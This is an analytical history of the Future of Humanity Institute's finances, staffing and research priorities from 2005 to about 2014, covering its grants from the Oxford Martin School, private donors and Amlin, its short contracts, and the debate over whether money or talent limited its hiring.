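FHI's yearly budget more than tripled in eight years. It was £203,665 for November 2005 to November 2006 and £263,113 for the following year. In *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, Beckstead (2014) reports a budget of about £700,000 for the year before the conversation, a figure he got from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI since 2011. Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI and warned readers that he might go easy on his employer, but this is unlikely to have affected a budget total.

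Most of the money came from the Martin School, first as a core grant and later through the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology (FutureTech). Private donors, the European Commission and the insurer Amlin provided most of the rest. Sandberg is the source for most of the figures in the table, but the donation figures for 2008 to 2009 come from FHI's annual report for that year.

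| Source | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, core grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | FHI's general work |
| European Commission, ENHANCE | 2006–2008 | Not in Sandberg's figures | Ethics of human enhancement |
| Private donors, one year only | October 2008–September 2009 | £230,987 | Support for FHI |
| Martin School, FutureTech | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
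| One private donor | 2012–2014 | £225,000 | Supplement to FutureTech |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Errors in insurers' risk models |
| Private donors, whole period | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Various |

Some rows overlap. The donations of 2008 to 2009 are part of the £760,000, and the £225,000 may be as well.

The records are much better for the early years. FHI published a report on November 2005 to July 2007, an annual report for October 2008 to September 2009 and an achievements report for 2008 to 2010, and the Internet Archive has copies of all three. In November 2012 Ó hÉigeartaigh was planning another report, but Timelines Wiki found none from the following years. FHI wrote progress reports for its institutional funders, but Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that the funders had asked FHI not to keep them online. For the years after 2010, readers have to rely on Sandberg's totals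 and on what staff told possible donors.

### Is the European money missing?

Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 to the Martin School, 20 per cent to Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. These figures leave no share for the European Commission, which funded ENHANCE, the project he calls the institute's first major one.

The amounts also suggest that Sandberg calculated his split only from the School's two grants, Amlin's money and donations. With donations of £760,000, these come to £4.16 million, of which the School gave 60 per cent, Amlin 22 per cent and donors 18 per cent. If the £225,000 for FutureTech came on top of the £760,000, the shares become 57, 20.5 and 22.5 per cent. Both sets of figures round to Sandberg's split.

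He also left out some later awards. In 2015 FHI's researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, and €2 million from the European Research Council. He had a reason to omit these awards, since FHI would have spent most of the money after the period he was describing. That reason cannot explain why he omitted ENHANCE, which ended in 2008. Perhaps the Uehiro Centre, FHI's partner in that project, held its European funding.

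The omission matters little for the period as a whole. The Commission would have had to pay FHI about £840,000 to bring the School's share down to half, which is unlikely given that FHI's first two annual budgets totalled £467,000. The omission matters more for 2006 to 2008, when FHI's income was so small that even a modest European grant would have been a large part of it.

### Did FHI leave half its budget unspent?

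The School's core grant of £1.3 million comes to £217,000 a year if "2006 to 2012" means six years, or £186,000 if it means seven. FHI's first budget was between these figures, so the School could have paid for nearly everything that year. Both annual grant figures are well below £300,000, which would have been an equal one-tenth share of the School's annual income.

FHI's complaints of being short of money would be hard to take seriously if it had left much of its budget unspent. Some years later, someone comparing its accounts online noticed that they listed spending of £135,815 for 2006 to 2007, only 52 per cent of the £263,113 budget, and asked whether the institute did not use all its money. Someone else replied that this seemed unlikely, because FHI was known to want more staff. The first person then wondered whether they had misread the tables.

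The £135,815 is probably what FHI had spent partway through the budget year. The figure comes from its first achievements report, which Timelines Wiki dates to 18 July 2007, and the budget year ran until November.

FHI was probably underspending by about a quarter. By 18 July, about eight and a half months into the year, it would have spent about £186,000 if it had spent its budget evenly. It had spent some £50,000 less. At that rate, it would have finished the year at about £192,000, or 73 per cent of the budget. If the accounts in the report stopped at the end of June, the projection rises to £204,000, or 77 per cent.

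Recruitment could explain much of that. Two research fellows, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel, joined only in December 2006, a month after the budget year began. FHI was still looking for another the following spring. Its job advertisement, *Research Fellow* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2007), had a closing date of 4 May, so the successful candidate is very unlikely to have been paid before the summer. Some bills may also have come in late, such as those for a workshop on brain emulation (copying a brain's workings into a computer) that FHI held at the end of May.

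FHI could also have unspent money and still be unable to afford another researcher. The advertised post was to last until 30 June 2009, and FHI needed to be confident of two years' salary before it offered anyone the job.

### One donor and a third of the budget

By 2008 private donors had become as important as the School. In its annual report for October 2008 to September 2009, FHI wrote that about half of its budget came from the School and about half from "a few visionary philanthropists". It listed the year's donations in five lines:

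- £161,308 from one philanthropist
- £46,072 from the Bright Horizons Foundation
- £13,435 from a second philanthropist
- £9,392 from a third
- £780 from everyone else

These come to £230,987. If that was half the budget, the whole budget was about £462,000. This is an estimate, because FHI gave the proportions roughly and may not have spent every donation in the year it arrived. But the School's half would also have been about £231,000, close to the average of £217,000 a year it paid over six years.

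The largest donor gave £161,308, which was 70 per cent of the private money and about 35 per cent of the whole budget. FHI's 2007 report put the annual cost of a research fellow at about £45,000, so the gift would have paid for three and a half fellows, or two or three by Ó hÉigeartaigh's higher estimates of 2014. FHI had only about three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, so if this donor had stopped giving, it would have had to save an amount equal to most or all of their pay.

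If the donor had withdrawn suddenly, FHI could have protected some posts by cutting conferences and travel, and the School's grant would have continued. There is no sign that the donor did so. But FHI did not name the donor, and the annual figure does not show whether the donation was a single gift or part of a longer commitment. The difference would have mattered greatly to anyone planning a two-year appointment.

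Donations on this scale were unusual for FHI. The £230,987 was 30 per cent of the £760,000 in private money it received in the ten years before 2016, and the largest donor alone gave 21 per cent. In the other nine years, FHI received an average of about £59,000 a year. If the £760,000 includes the donation for FutureTech, that average falls to about £34,000 without it, less than the cost of one researcher.

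### Martin's matching offer

Martin made his matching offer in March 2009, halfway through that unusually good year. FHI had donors, but the terms did not suit it. Martin would match only donations of at least $1 million made before 12 March 2010, according to the James Martin 21st Century School's newsletter. All of FHI's donations for the year came to less than a third of that minimum, which was about £720,000 at the exchange rate newspapers used at the time.

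A project also received only half of Martin's matching money, and the other half went to the School. If a donor gave a project $1 million, Martin added $1 million, and the project ended up with $1.5 million. The School planned to use its half for seed funding, new opportunities and reaching wider audiences.

More than 35 groups applied for matched funding, and the James Martin 21st Century School chose 19 projects. Several existing institutes, including those on migration, ageing and stem cells, won money for additional work. FHI appeared in the list of institutes without a new project, and it is unclear whether it applied.

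The Institute may have benefited indirectly from the matching money. The School's half was worth $25 million, and in August 2010 the School approved a new programme under Bostrom. The timing suggests a connection, though the School did not announce which of its funds would pay for the programme.

### How FutureTech replaced the core grant

The School first called FutureTech the Programme on Future Technologies. According to the Oxford Martin School's *New integrative research to be developed on future technologies* (2010), Bostrom was to direct it with Bill Roscoe, a computer scientist who co-directed the School's Institute for the Future of Computing. The physicist David Deutsch would be a senior adviser. The programme would study the long-term future of computing, rapid technological change and existential risks, drawing on FHI, Roscoe's institute and Savulescu's programme on the ethics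 of the new biosciences. The School expected research to begin in the coming academic year, but FutureTech did not launch until September 2011, near the end of that academic year.

FutureTech was formally a separate programme shared among several groups, but in practice it was largely a second grant to FHI. *New AI risks research institute at Oxford*, a post on LessWrong, described it as "roughly a spin-off of FHI", and Sandberg counts its £1.2 million as FHI's second major round of funding from the School. Beckstead notes that the two shared a director and premises, and treats them as one organisation.

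The Oxford Martin School has given two dates for the end of its support. Its page *The Future of Humanity Institute* says that its "direct funding" ended in 2012, while the School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) says that it funded FHI until 2015. Both dates are right if the later one includes the FutureTech grant, since the core grant ended in 2012 and the School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* gives 2015 as the end of FutureTech. Sandberg's dates for FutureTech, 2012 to 2014, are probably a little too narrow, because Ó hÉigeartaigh expected one of FHI's two large projects, the one that paid Bostrom, to run until August 2015.

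FutureTech brought in £300,000 a year if spread over the four years from September 2011 to August 2015, or £400,000 a year over Sandberg's three years, compared with about £200,000 a year from the earlier core grant. The School therefore paid Bostrom's researchers more after it stopped funding FHI directly. But the new money was for a programme with a stated subject and an end date, and some of it went to research outside FHI's main interests, such as Carl Frey's work on employment.

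By April 2014 FHI also relied on FutureTech, a project ending in August 2015, to pay Bostrom's salary and fund what Ó hÉigeartaigh called the institute's core processes: visitors, research associates, conferences, workshops and websites. He had not yet found anyone to pay for these afterwards, so FHI risked losing the funding for its director's salary. It had already nearly lost some of its researchers when the core grant ended.

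Sandberg does not identify the private donor who added £225,000 to FutureTech, but it may have been the investor Alexander Tamas. Tamas paid for the fellowship of Daniel Dewey, an AI researcher who arrived in 2012. Dewey's funding was due to last until summer 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh put the full cost of a researcher at £77,000 a year, or £231,000 for three years, which is close to the amount donated.

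### The gap in 2012 and the agreement with Amlin

FutureTech did not fund all of FHI's staff. In November 2012 FHI was paying two of its best-known researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, from "non-assigned" money until it could find grants for them, according to *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg was then in his seventh year at FHI. Armstrong called the prospects for academic funding "a bit iffy, with some possible hopes", but Ó hÉigeartaigh was more optimistic.

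Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a franker account in December 2013, in the comments on Chris Hallquist's LessWrong post *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR*. A grant had ended and FHI had failed to replace it. The institute was "heavily dependent" on its negotiations with an insurer to keep key researchers and the core staff. It had used up its reserve the year before to keep Armstrong and Sandberg. He did not name the grant, but the School's core grant is the most likely candidate.

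The insurer was Amlin, which also sold reinsurance (insurance for insurance companies). FHI already had some contacts in the industry. One of its research associates, Peter Taylor, had started the Lighthill Risk Network to bring scientific knowledge of risk to insurers. According to Sandberg, Amlin came to FHI with a problem about the mathematical models insurers use to estimate catastrophe losses. These models are complicated and imperfect, and many companies use the same ones.

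If ten insurers cover houses along the same coast and each makes its own estimate of the chance of a severe hurricane, some will be too optimistic and others too cautious, and the cautious ones will have enough money to pay their customers when one hits. But if all ten use a model that puts the chance at 1 in 200 a year when it is really 1 in 50, none of them will hold enough capital. Their reinsurers may have used the same model and be short of money too. One error can then threaten the whole market, which economists call systemic risk. Banks' shared assumptions about mortgages had a similar effect in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2008.

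FHI and Amlin announced their agreement on 30 May 2013. According to the Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013), Amlin would pay for three full-time researchers and a project leader for three years, under Bostrom's direction. Simon Beale, Amlin's chief underwriting officer, expected the industry to understand its own models and decisions better. Amlin paid £0.9 million, or £300,000 a year. Sandberg believes this was the Oxford philosophy department's first collaboration with industry, and says the work was useful but "not a natural fit" for FHI.

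Industry money rescued the institute's finances. Besides the researchers, it paid for an administrator, who also worked as Bostrom's personal assistant, and a second project manager. Until then, Ó hÉigeartaigh had been raising funds, managing staff, dealing with journalists and organising conferences while also trying to do research. Academic grants rarely covered administrative work, because applicants had to keep their budgets "lean and tight" to win.

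He also saw an advantage in getting the money from an insurer. An insurer was unlikely to give £0.9 million to a small charity working on existential risk, so FHI was not taking it from anyone with similar aims. He joked that he preferred money from companies that would otherwise sponsor rugby teams.

Martin died in June 2013, less than a month after the announcement. His death did not interrupt FHI's income, since the School had its own endowment and had already committed to FutureTech. But FHI lost an influential supporter after its core grant from his School had ended.

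### Was FHI short of money?

FHI's staff thought throughout this period that the institute was short of money. Sandberg calls the early years "funding-constrained", and Bostrom complained of having to chase academic grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2013 that in his two and a half years as manager there had always been people FHI wanted but could not hire. In late 2012, for example, it advertised a post and found four excellent candidates, but could pay only one. It hired another a year later, and a third went to a different project.

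Many potential donors to FHI were also considering the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit that worked on risks from AI and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In an online comparison of the two, one person noted that FHI had raised a lot more money, and another converted its estimated budget for 2008 to 2009 into about $711,000. These comparisons made FHI look somewhat richer than it was, because part of its income went back to Oxford in rent and charges. Ó hÉigeartaigh later put the university's infrastructure charge alone at £8,000 per researcher each year.

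There is some evidence that money was not FHI's main limit before 2012. A participant in *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* wrote that FHI could make good use of small donations that year, but that a shortage of suitable staff had held it back more in the previous few years. The unfilled post of 2007 fits this view, though Sandberg, who was there, remembers it differently. Both accounts could be right about different years, since two or three good appointments would have used up most of the core grant.

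By the end of 2013 some outsiders had come to share the staff's view. One donor commenting on *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR* had decided to give to FHI that year because it had to work with an insurance company "to stay afloat", while MIRI had met the target in all its fundraisers.

FHI had less money to use as it saw fit in 2013–14 than five years before, although its budget had grown by about half, from £462,000 to £700,000. Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that only about 20 per cent of the 2013–14 income came from philanthropists. That is some £140,000, compared with £231,000 in 2008–09, and part of it was for Dewey's fellowship. The School's core grant had also ended. FHI also had more staff to support, with 13 by the end of 2013, up from four or five in 2011.

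Almost everything else came from two projects, FutureTech and Amlin. At £300,000 a year each, they would have made up 86 per cent of the budget, consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's statement to Beckstead that industry and academic funders supplied more than 80 per cent. One project was due to end in August 2015 and the other in April 2016. FHI had no guaranteed grant income after that, although it had just won a grant from the Leverhulme Trust for research on population ethics and expected further applications to succeed.

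In April 2014 FHI had about £100,000 in reserves and general funds, enough to run the institute for seven weeks or to keep two researchers for just under a year at minimum cost. It had recently spent some of its reserves on two researchers who were between grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh said such gaps happened "quite frequently".

FHI's funding remained insecure for some time after its income grew. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), an American grant-maker, reported that FHI was spending about £1 million a year and had £327,000 in unrestricted reserves, enough for about four months. Its academic grants were still "lumpy and hard to predict". Open Philanthropy thought FHI needed a little over a year's reserves before it could comfortably offer people jobs that did not depend on the next grant.

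Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agreed with the outsiders. He wrote that FHI could usually find a grant for something reasonably close to what it wanted to do, and that he would be very reluctant to see donors divert too much money from organisations with fewer options. FHI's affiliation with Oxford gave it access to academic funders, and its work on risk had attracted an insurer. It could therefore approach a wider range of funders than the Singularity Institute could, even if its staff were right that they lacked money they could spend freely. Ó hÉigeartaigh ranked rebuilding the reserve first among his uses for new donations and hiring more researchers last.

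## Who worked there and on what terms

At least twelve people held paid research or management posts at FHI between 2005 and 2013, but for about a year it had only two researchers. Of the people Bostrom hired before 2011, only Anders Sandberg was still there at the end of 2013. FHI also had research associates, who worked with its staff but got no salary from it.

### The paid staff

Most of the dates in the table come from Timelines Wiki. Those for Müller and Frey are estimates.

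| Name | Field | Work at FHI | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | Director | From 2005 |
| Anders Sandberg | Computational neuroscience | Cognitive enhancement, brain emulation, catastrophic risk | From January 2006 |
| Rebecca Roache | Philosophy | Ethics of human enhancement and new technology | 2006 to 2011 at the latest |
| Rafaela Hillerbrand | Philosophy of risk | Decisions under risk and uncertainty | December 2006 to October 2008 |
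| Nicholas Shackel | Philosophy | Theoretical ethics | From December 2006, probably to 2009 at the latest |
| Eric Mandelbaum | Philosophy of mind | Cognitive science and philosophy | June 2010 to July 2011 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Research management | Fundraising, staff, events, some research | From 2011 |
| Stuart Armstrong | Mathematics | AI safety and forecasting | From 2011 |
| Daniel Dewey | Computer science | Machine superintelligence | From 2012 |
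| Vincent Müller | Philosophy | Artificial intelligence, conferences | Probably from 2012 or earlier |
| Carl Frey | Economics | Technology and employment | From 2012 or 2013 |
| Nick Beckstead | Philosophy | Priorities for the long-term future | June 2013 to November 2014 |

Three sources support 2011 as the year Armstrong joined FHI. Timelines Wiki gives September 2011, and Sandberg gives only the year. AI Speakers Agency's *Dr. Stuart Armstrong* says he became research director of InhibOx, a biotechnology company, in 2008 and spent three years there before moving to FHI. A speakers' agency is a weak source, but its dates fit the other two. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Stuart Armstrong*, he had a doctorate in mathematics from Oxford, and his work at FHI included how to turn humanity's partly defined values into goals for an AI.

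Applications for Dewey's post closed on 27 February 2012. It was a three-year fellowship and his funding ran until summer 2015, so he probably started in the summer of 2012.

Timelines Wiki lists Müller and Frey as joining in 2013, which is probably too late for both. A caption to one of Sandberg's photographs places Müller at an FHI seminar in May 2012. He may not have worked there yet, since Owain Evans is in the same picture and FHI hired him three years later. But Sandberg also gives Müller much of the credit for the institute's AI conferences, one of which FHI held in December 2012. As for Frey, FHI advertised in February 2012 for someone to study the social and economic effects of new technology, with applications closing on 9 April. Sandberg forwarded the advertisement to a transhumanist mailing list (Sandberg 2012, *New position with the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*).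 If this was Frey's job, he probably started later that year. In September 2013 he and Michael Osborne published their well-known study of which jobs computers could take over.

It is harder to tell when Toby Ord and Eric Drexler joined. Ough calls Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, one of Bostrom's first selections, and Drexler, an engineer famous for his ideas about nanotechnology, "another early hire". Ord worked with the institute early on. He and Bostrom published a paper in July 2006, and a photograph in Sandberg's report shows him at an FHI discussion in 2008. But FHI seems not to have paid him for this work. In a 2011 discussion of the institute's finances, someone wrote that Ord was a research associate and drew his salary from an Oxford college where he taught.

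In November 2012 Armstrong told readers of *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI had "giving what we can" on its staff. Ord had helped found the charity of that name, so he was probably on the payroll by then. By April 2014 FHI had won a grant that would fund him.

In the same answer, Armstrong listed Drexler, Robin Hanson and Milan Ćirković among the individuals FHI tended to interact with. He is unlikely to have described a salaried colleague this way. Drexler took part in the May 2012 seminar, but he probably did not become an employee until after 2012. Ough may be using "hire" loosely for anyone Bostrom brought into the group.

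### What the unpaid associates added

FHI's annual report for 2008 to 2009 described research associates as unsalaried. George Mason University paid Hanson, for example. Some associates gave money to the institute, according to a commenter on Sotala's (2011) blog post *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, which compared FHI with the Singularity Institute.

Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias on 20 November 2006 with FHI's support. It covered why people reason badly and how they might do better, which was one of FHI's three main interests, along with enhancement and catastrophic risk. An early version of the site listed 21 contributors, of whom only Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache and Shackel were on FHI's payroll. The others included economists, philosophers and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI from the Singularity Institute.

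A blog suited ideas that were not ready for a journal. On 1 January 2009 Bostrom used it to propose how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. You imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true, then do what the parliament would decide. Even a small group of delegates can win on the issues most important under their theory by bargaining with the others. Bostrom mentioned a paper in progress with Ord, but it had not appeared nine years later.

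Overcoming Bias also led to the forum LessWrong, which had over a million unique visitors by the end of 2010. FHI and the Singularity Institute both claimed credit for it. Sotala credited the Singularity Institute, because Yudkowsky had largely created LessWrong. Someone replied that FHI had contributed mainly an endorsement, a link and Hanson's writing. This seems fair for LessWrong, but FHI has a better claim to some of the credit for Overcoming Bias.

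By July 2007, Peter Taylor had set up the Lighthill Risk Network in conjunction with FHI's programme on global catastrophic risk. The network was meant to give insurers and other financial firms access to scientists who studied all kinds of dangers.

Ćirković, the astronomer who had edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, contributed to research more directly. In 2010 he, Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper on the "anthropic shadow". Suppose that 1,000 planets are equally suited to intelligent life and that a huge asteroid sterilises 500 of them. Astronomers can exist only on the other 500, and none of them will find a recent impact of that size on their own planet. If they conclude that such impacts are very rare, they will be wrong. Our own record of past disasters is biased in the same way, most strongly for the disasters most likely to have prevented us from existing.

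Ord's work with Sandberg and Hillerbrand on very small probabilities also shows that the payroll is a poor guide to who did FHI's research. By the time their paper, "Probing the Improbable", came out, Hillerbrand had left FHI and Ord was an associate, so FHI was paying only Sandberg. The paper began from the fact that calculations can be wrong. Suppose a safety study finds a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth. If one such study in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the true danger in those cases averages one in ten thousand, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the study's own figure.

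Associates cost FHI very little, but Bostrom could not tell them what to work on. A commenter on Sotala's comparison doubted that most of them were interested in existential risk. This was unfair to Ćirković, but a donor could reasonably have the same doubt.

### From three researchers to two, and then to seven

Sandberg counts three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. The table lists four by December 2006, so either the number varied or he did not count someone paid from a shared project.

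FHI then shrank. In its report on 2008 to 2010, which Sotala quotes, the institute said it had been "understaffed for much of this period". Roache had been on maternity leave for the previous year, and Mandelbaum, chosen from more than 170 applicants, had started only two months earlier. So for half of the two years, the research staff had been just Bostrom and Sandberg.

This explanation is accurate but incomplete, since Roache's leave accounts for only one missing person. Hillerbrand had left in October 2008, and Shackel must have left by the time only two researchers remained. FHI did not advertise Mandelbaum's fellowship until September 2009. Applications closed on 14 October, and he started nearly eight months later, in June 2010.

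The institute had become smaller than its published work suggested, and it depended heavily on both Bostrom and Sandberg. The same report highlighted 22 journal articles and mentioned 34 book chapters, 95 lectures and conference presentations, and about 100 media appearances since January 2009. It also named 23 groups or events that had received policy advice, all of it from Bostrom or Sandberg. Sotala looked up the 22 articles and found 59 citations in total, 39 of them to one paper on cognitive enhancement by the same two men.

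Staffing began to recover in 2011, with Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh. A LessWrong notice, *Future of Humanity Institute hiring postdocs from philosophy, math, CS*, advertised two fellowships with FutureTech. In November 2012 Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that the full-time research team had grown to seven, the largest in FHI's history. He did not name them, but Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong, Dewey, Müller, Frey and Ord would make seven.

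By April 2014, according to Beckstead, FHI's budget paid for nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator, and four research associates were also active. FHI had advertised for a project manager in *Vacancy at the Future of Humanity Institute*, seeking someone who could coordinate the Amlin research, find new funding and contribute across the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been dividing his time between Oxford and Cambridge, was by then moving most of his working week to Cambridge's new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

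### Contracts, duties and pay

Research fellows at FHI did not have to teach, a considerable privilege for a young philosopher, but they had some duties besides their own research. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Vacancy*, the notice for what was probably Mandelbaum's post, listed an independent programme of research, help with Bostrom's research, and examining and administrative duties for the philosophy faculty "as required". Ó hÉigeartaigh later estimated that a researcher typically did some work with policymakers and the media and produced about four papers a year as sole or main author, which is a lot for a philosopher but less so for a scientist.

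In 2009 the salary was between £28,839 and £38,757, on Oxford's ordinary scale for postdoctoral researchers. In early 2012 the same grade paid £29,099 to £39,107, which was less than 1 per cent more, although prices had risen by about a tenth.

Contracts varied in length. Mandelbaum's post was for two years, Dewey's was for three, and the socio-economic post offered one year full-time or two years part-time. The shortest was a fellowship on the foundations and future of artificial intelligence, which was to run from 30 January to 30 September 2012. Applications closed a week before the starting date, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *James Martin Postdoctoral Research Fellowship* (2012). ISPR Presence News' *Job* (2012), which carried the notice for Dewey's fellowship, said that the work would not involve building AI applications and that a mathematician or philosopher could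 apply as well as a computer scientist.

Sandberg defends short contracts. He writes that firing someone at Oxford was "basically impossible", so the institute could take a chance on an unusual candidate only if the job ended automatically after two or three years. He guesses that FHI offered an extension to about 30 per cent of the people it hired over its 19 years, which include the late 2010s, when the institute was much larger. He adds that the system selected people who loved the work over people who wanted a career.

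Short contracts must also have put off good people who wanted a secure job or could not afford to move for a short one. Mandelbaum left after about thirteen months for a regular philosophy post. Not all of FHI's staff at the time saw short contracts as an advantage. When someone asked in November 2012 what the institute would do with more money, Armstrong said it would, among other things, put current staff on longer contracts.

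An eight-month fellowship is also too short for a sensible trial, since a researcher might need most of that time to get one paper accepted. FHI more likely offered it because it had money left that it had to spend by September. The Martin School's direct funding ended that year.

In June 2011 Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, told donors that a two-year post would cost about $200,000. This was roughly £125,000, or a little over £60,000 a year. The fellow's salary made up only about half to two-thirds of the cost, and the rest paid for expenses such as travel, conferences, journal fees and a share of the administration. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave Beckstead similar figures in 2014, saying that a researcher cost £55,000 a year with only an office, national insurance, a pension and bare essentials, and £77,000 with travel, events and administrative support. Posts funded by government research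 councils cost considerably more, because the university charged those funders for a fuller share of its expenses. It usually waived this extra charge for posts funded by donors.

### What the appointment panels could judge

Bostrom told Ough that he wanted "brainpower especially", along with a willingness to work where nobody had yet agreed on a method. A panel that included faculty from outside the institute could judge brainpower fairly well, but the willingness was much harder to judge, because a candidate who had worked in such an area might have few publications that a philosopher would recognise.

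According to Sandberg, the institute could in practice hire only people with a conventional academic background. He says this worked against minorities and in some cases practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. He does not date these cases, so they may be from after 2013. The written rules were looser, since the 2009 notice allowed "a comparable level of publications" in place of a doctorate.

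Yudkowsky, for instance, had left school to teach himself. FHI could publish a chapter with him, invite him to its 2008 conference and share a blog with him, but it would have found it very hard to hire him.

There is also a good case for the panels. Bostrom knew Sandberg from the Extropians, the transhumanist discussion group, and when Sandberg started work the two lodged in a house owned by the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, where Bostrom collected the rent. Sandberg turned out to be an excellent appointment, but a university should not let a director hire friends without anyone else's agreement. Outside panel members also had to be satisfied that a candidate could do academic work, which protected the faculty's reputation and a young researcher who would probably need another job in three years.

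### Was FHI short of money or of suitable people?

Donations to FHI would do little good if it had nobody suitable to hire. In the LessWrong discussion of June 2011, Shulman said that funding limited the number of posts, but he warned that new recruits would on average be less productive than Bostrom, since it was hard to get academics to take up a research agenda other than their own. Some of FHI's hires had done essentially no work relevant to existential risk. Shulman guessed that the institute got the equivalent of one Sandberg or Ord from every two or three appointments.

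At $200,000 per appointment, FHI therefore had to spend $400,000 to $600,000 to find one such researcher, so the shortage of suitable people also made it short of money. Keeping a good researcher for two more years cost only $200,000 and carried far less risk. This helps explain why, in 2013, Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to rebuild the reserve that paid people between grants before he hired anyone new.

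Shulman expected good researchers to accumulate, because weaker ones were more likely to leave. His guess of one in two or three is close to Sandberg's figure of 30 per cent for extensions, but the two figures measure different things. Some good researchers left for better jobs, and FHI could lose others when a grant ended.

Bostrom took part in the same discussion. He thought a high fraction of any unrestricted donation would go to research that people worried about AI would value, but admitted that this depended on whom he could recruit. He described having to choose between a weaker researcher with a long record in the area and a slightly stronger one who might end up doing irrelevant work.

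By November 2012 opinion had moved towards seeing money as the limit on hiring. John Maxwell, who wrote the post on FHI's room for more funding, reported Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that over the past year there had been "quite a number of talented researchers" whom FHI had very much wanted to employ but could not. Armstrong wrote that the institute got far more high-quality applications than it had places, and named Beckstead as one person they had in mind. Even the participant who thought a shortage of staff had held FHI back in earlier years agreed that it now had more use for small donations.

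Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked for FHI and were hoping for donations, so their view needs some independent support. Beckstead, whom FHI hired in June 2013, provides a little. When he prepared his questions for Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2014, he noted that he thought he had been someone FHI wanted but could not afford.

For the years before 2011, the evidence suggests that lack of money was not the main limit on hiring. FHI received about £231,000 in donations between October 2008 and September 2009, roughly half its budget, yet for much of the following year it had only two researchers. It also had plenty of applicants. One reader of the Future of Humanity Institute's *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009) expected stiff competition because he had seen the post advertised everywhere that people discussed futurism, transhumanism or computer ethics. Over 170 people applied, and FHI chose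 someone whose publications included a paper on John Locke and the philosophy of perception, and who left about a year later. Money may still have caused part of the delay in hiring, since a donation for one year did not guarantee two years' salary.

The argument came up again in December 2013, in *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR*. One participant had heard staff of FHI and similar organisations say that they needed qualified people much more than money. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that getting the right people mattered most, but that he did not see how FHI could hire another qualified person if one were presented to it that day. The following April he told Beckstead that a shortage of talent would matter more if FHI suddenly received a large sum such as £2 million, though he thought a more systematic search would easily solve this.

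He was probably too optimistic about the search. FHI did become much richer, and Sandberg recalls that plenty of people applied whenever it advertised a job. But he and his colleagues often found the candidates too narrow and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. In 2018 the institute started a two-year programme to train suitable researchers itself.

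## Did the funding decide what was studied?

In June 2011 a few people who were considering donations to FHI argued online about whether its staff would spend the money on the right subjects. Bostrom joined in and wrote that much of the scatter in FHI's research came from a lack of unrestricted funds and of guarantees about future funding. Without enough private donors, he said, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and this forced the institute to do some work less relevant to the problems it wanted to study. Sandberg quotes the comment in his history of FHI and gives much the same account.

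FHI's research changed a great deal, from a strong emphasis on human enhancement in its first years to a growing emphasis on AI after 2010. If Bostrom was right, part of that history reflects what funders wanted. The evidence for his view is strongest for the insurance research that began in 2013. It is much weaker for ENHANCE, the European project on human enhancement, although that was FHI's first major project and at first seems the obvious example.

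### Three explanations for the scatter

Bostrom's explanation is plausible, because a small institute without an endowment has to apply for the grants that exist, and each grant comes with a subject. Sandberg thinks that "a fair amount" of what FHI published in its first two years may have been research done to fulfil grants. The need to win grants could also have influenced research when FHI had no such grant. Sandberg mentions no large project grant between the end of ENHANCE in 2008 and the start of FutureTech in 2011, and donors supplied about half the budget in 2008–09. But a philosopher hoping to win a grant in 2012 would still have needed publications in 2010 that the referees would recognise. This may be why Bostrom complained about the lack of guarantees as well as the lack of money.

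Some prospective donors thought instead that academics study what interests them, whoever is paying. One of them could see only Bostrom and Sandberg, and perhaps Robin Hanson, doing research related to AI risk, and expected much less than half of any extra money to go to such research. FHI's record gives this view some support. In 2010, when most of its known income was for general purposes, it appointed Eric Mandelbaum, who worked on the philosophy of mind. A weaker example is a 2007 volume of essays on Wittgenstein, which none of FHI's funders is likely to have asked for. Timelines Wiki lists it among FHI's publications because it counts one of the editors, Guy Kahane, as a member of the institute. However, he does not seem to have been one of FHI's salaried fellows, so the book is little evidence of how FHI used its money.

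FHI may also have chosen to be broad. In its first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom described "an opportunistic research agenda". He meant that FHI would pick questions that it could analyse and on which a new insight would do most to help humanity steer its future. Under this policy, researchers might skip a hugely important question because nobody knows how to begin, and take a smaller one that they could settle in a few months. FHI had already promised an "evolving research agenda" on its founding web page. According to Sandberg, the staff began discussing how to set priorities very early and accepted that other people should handle many worthy topics.

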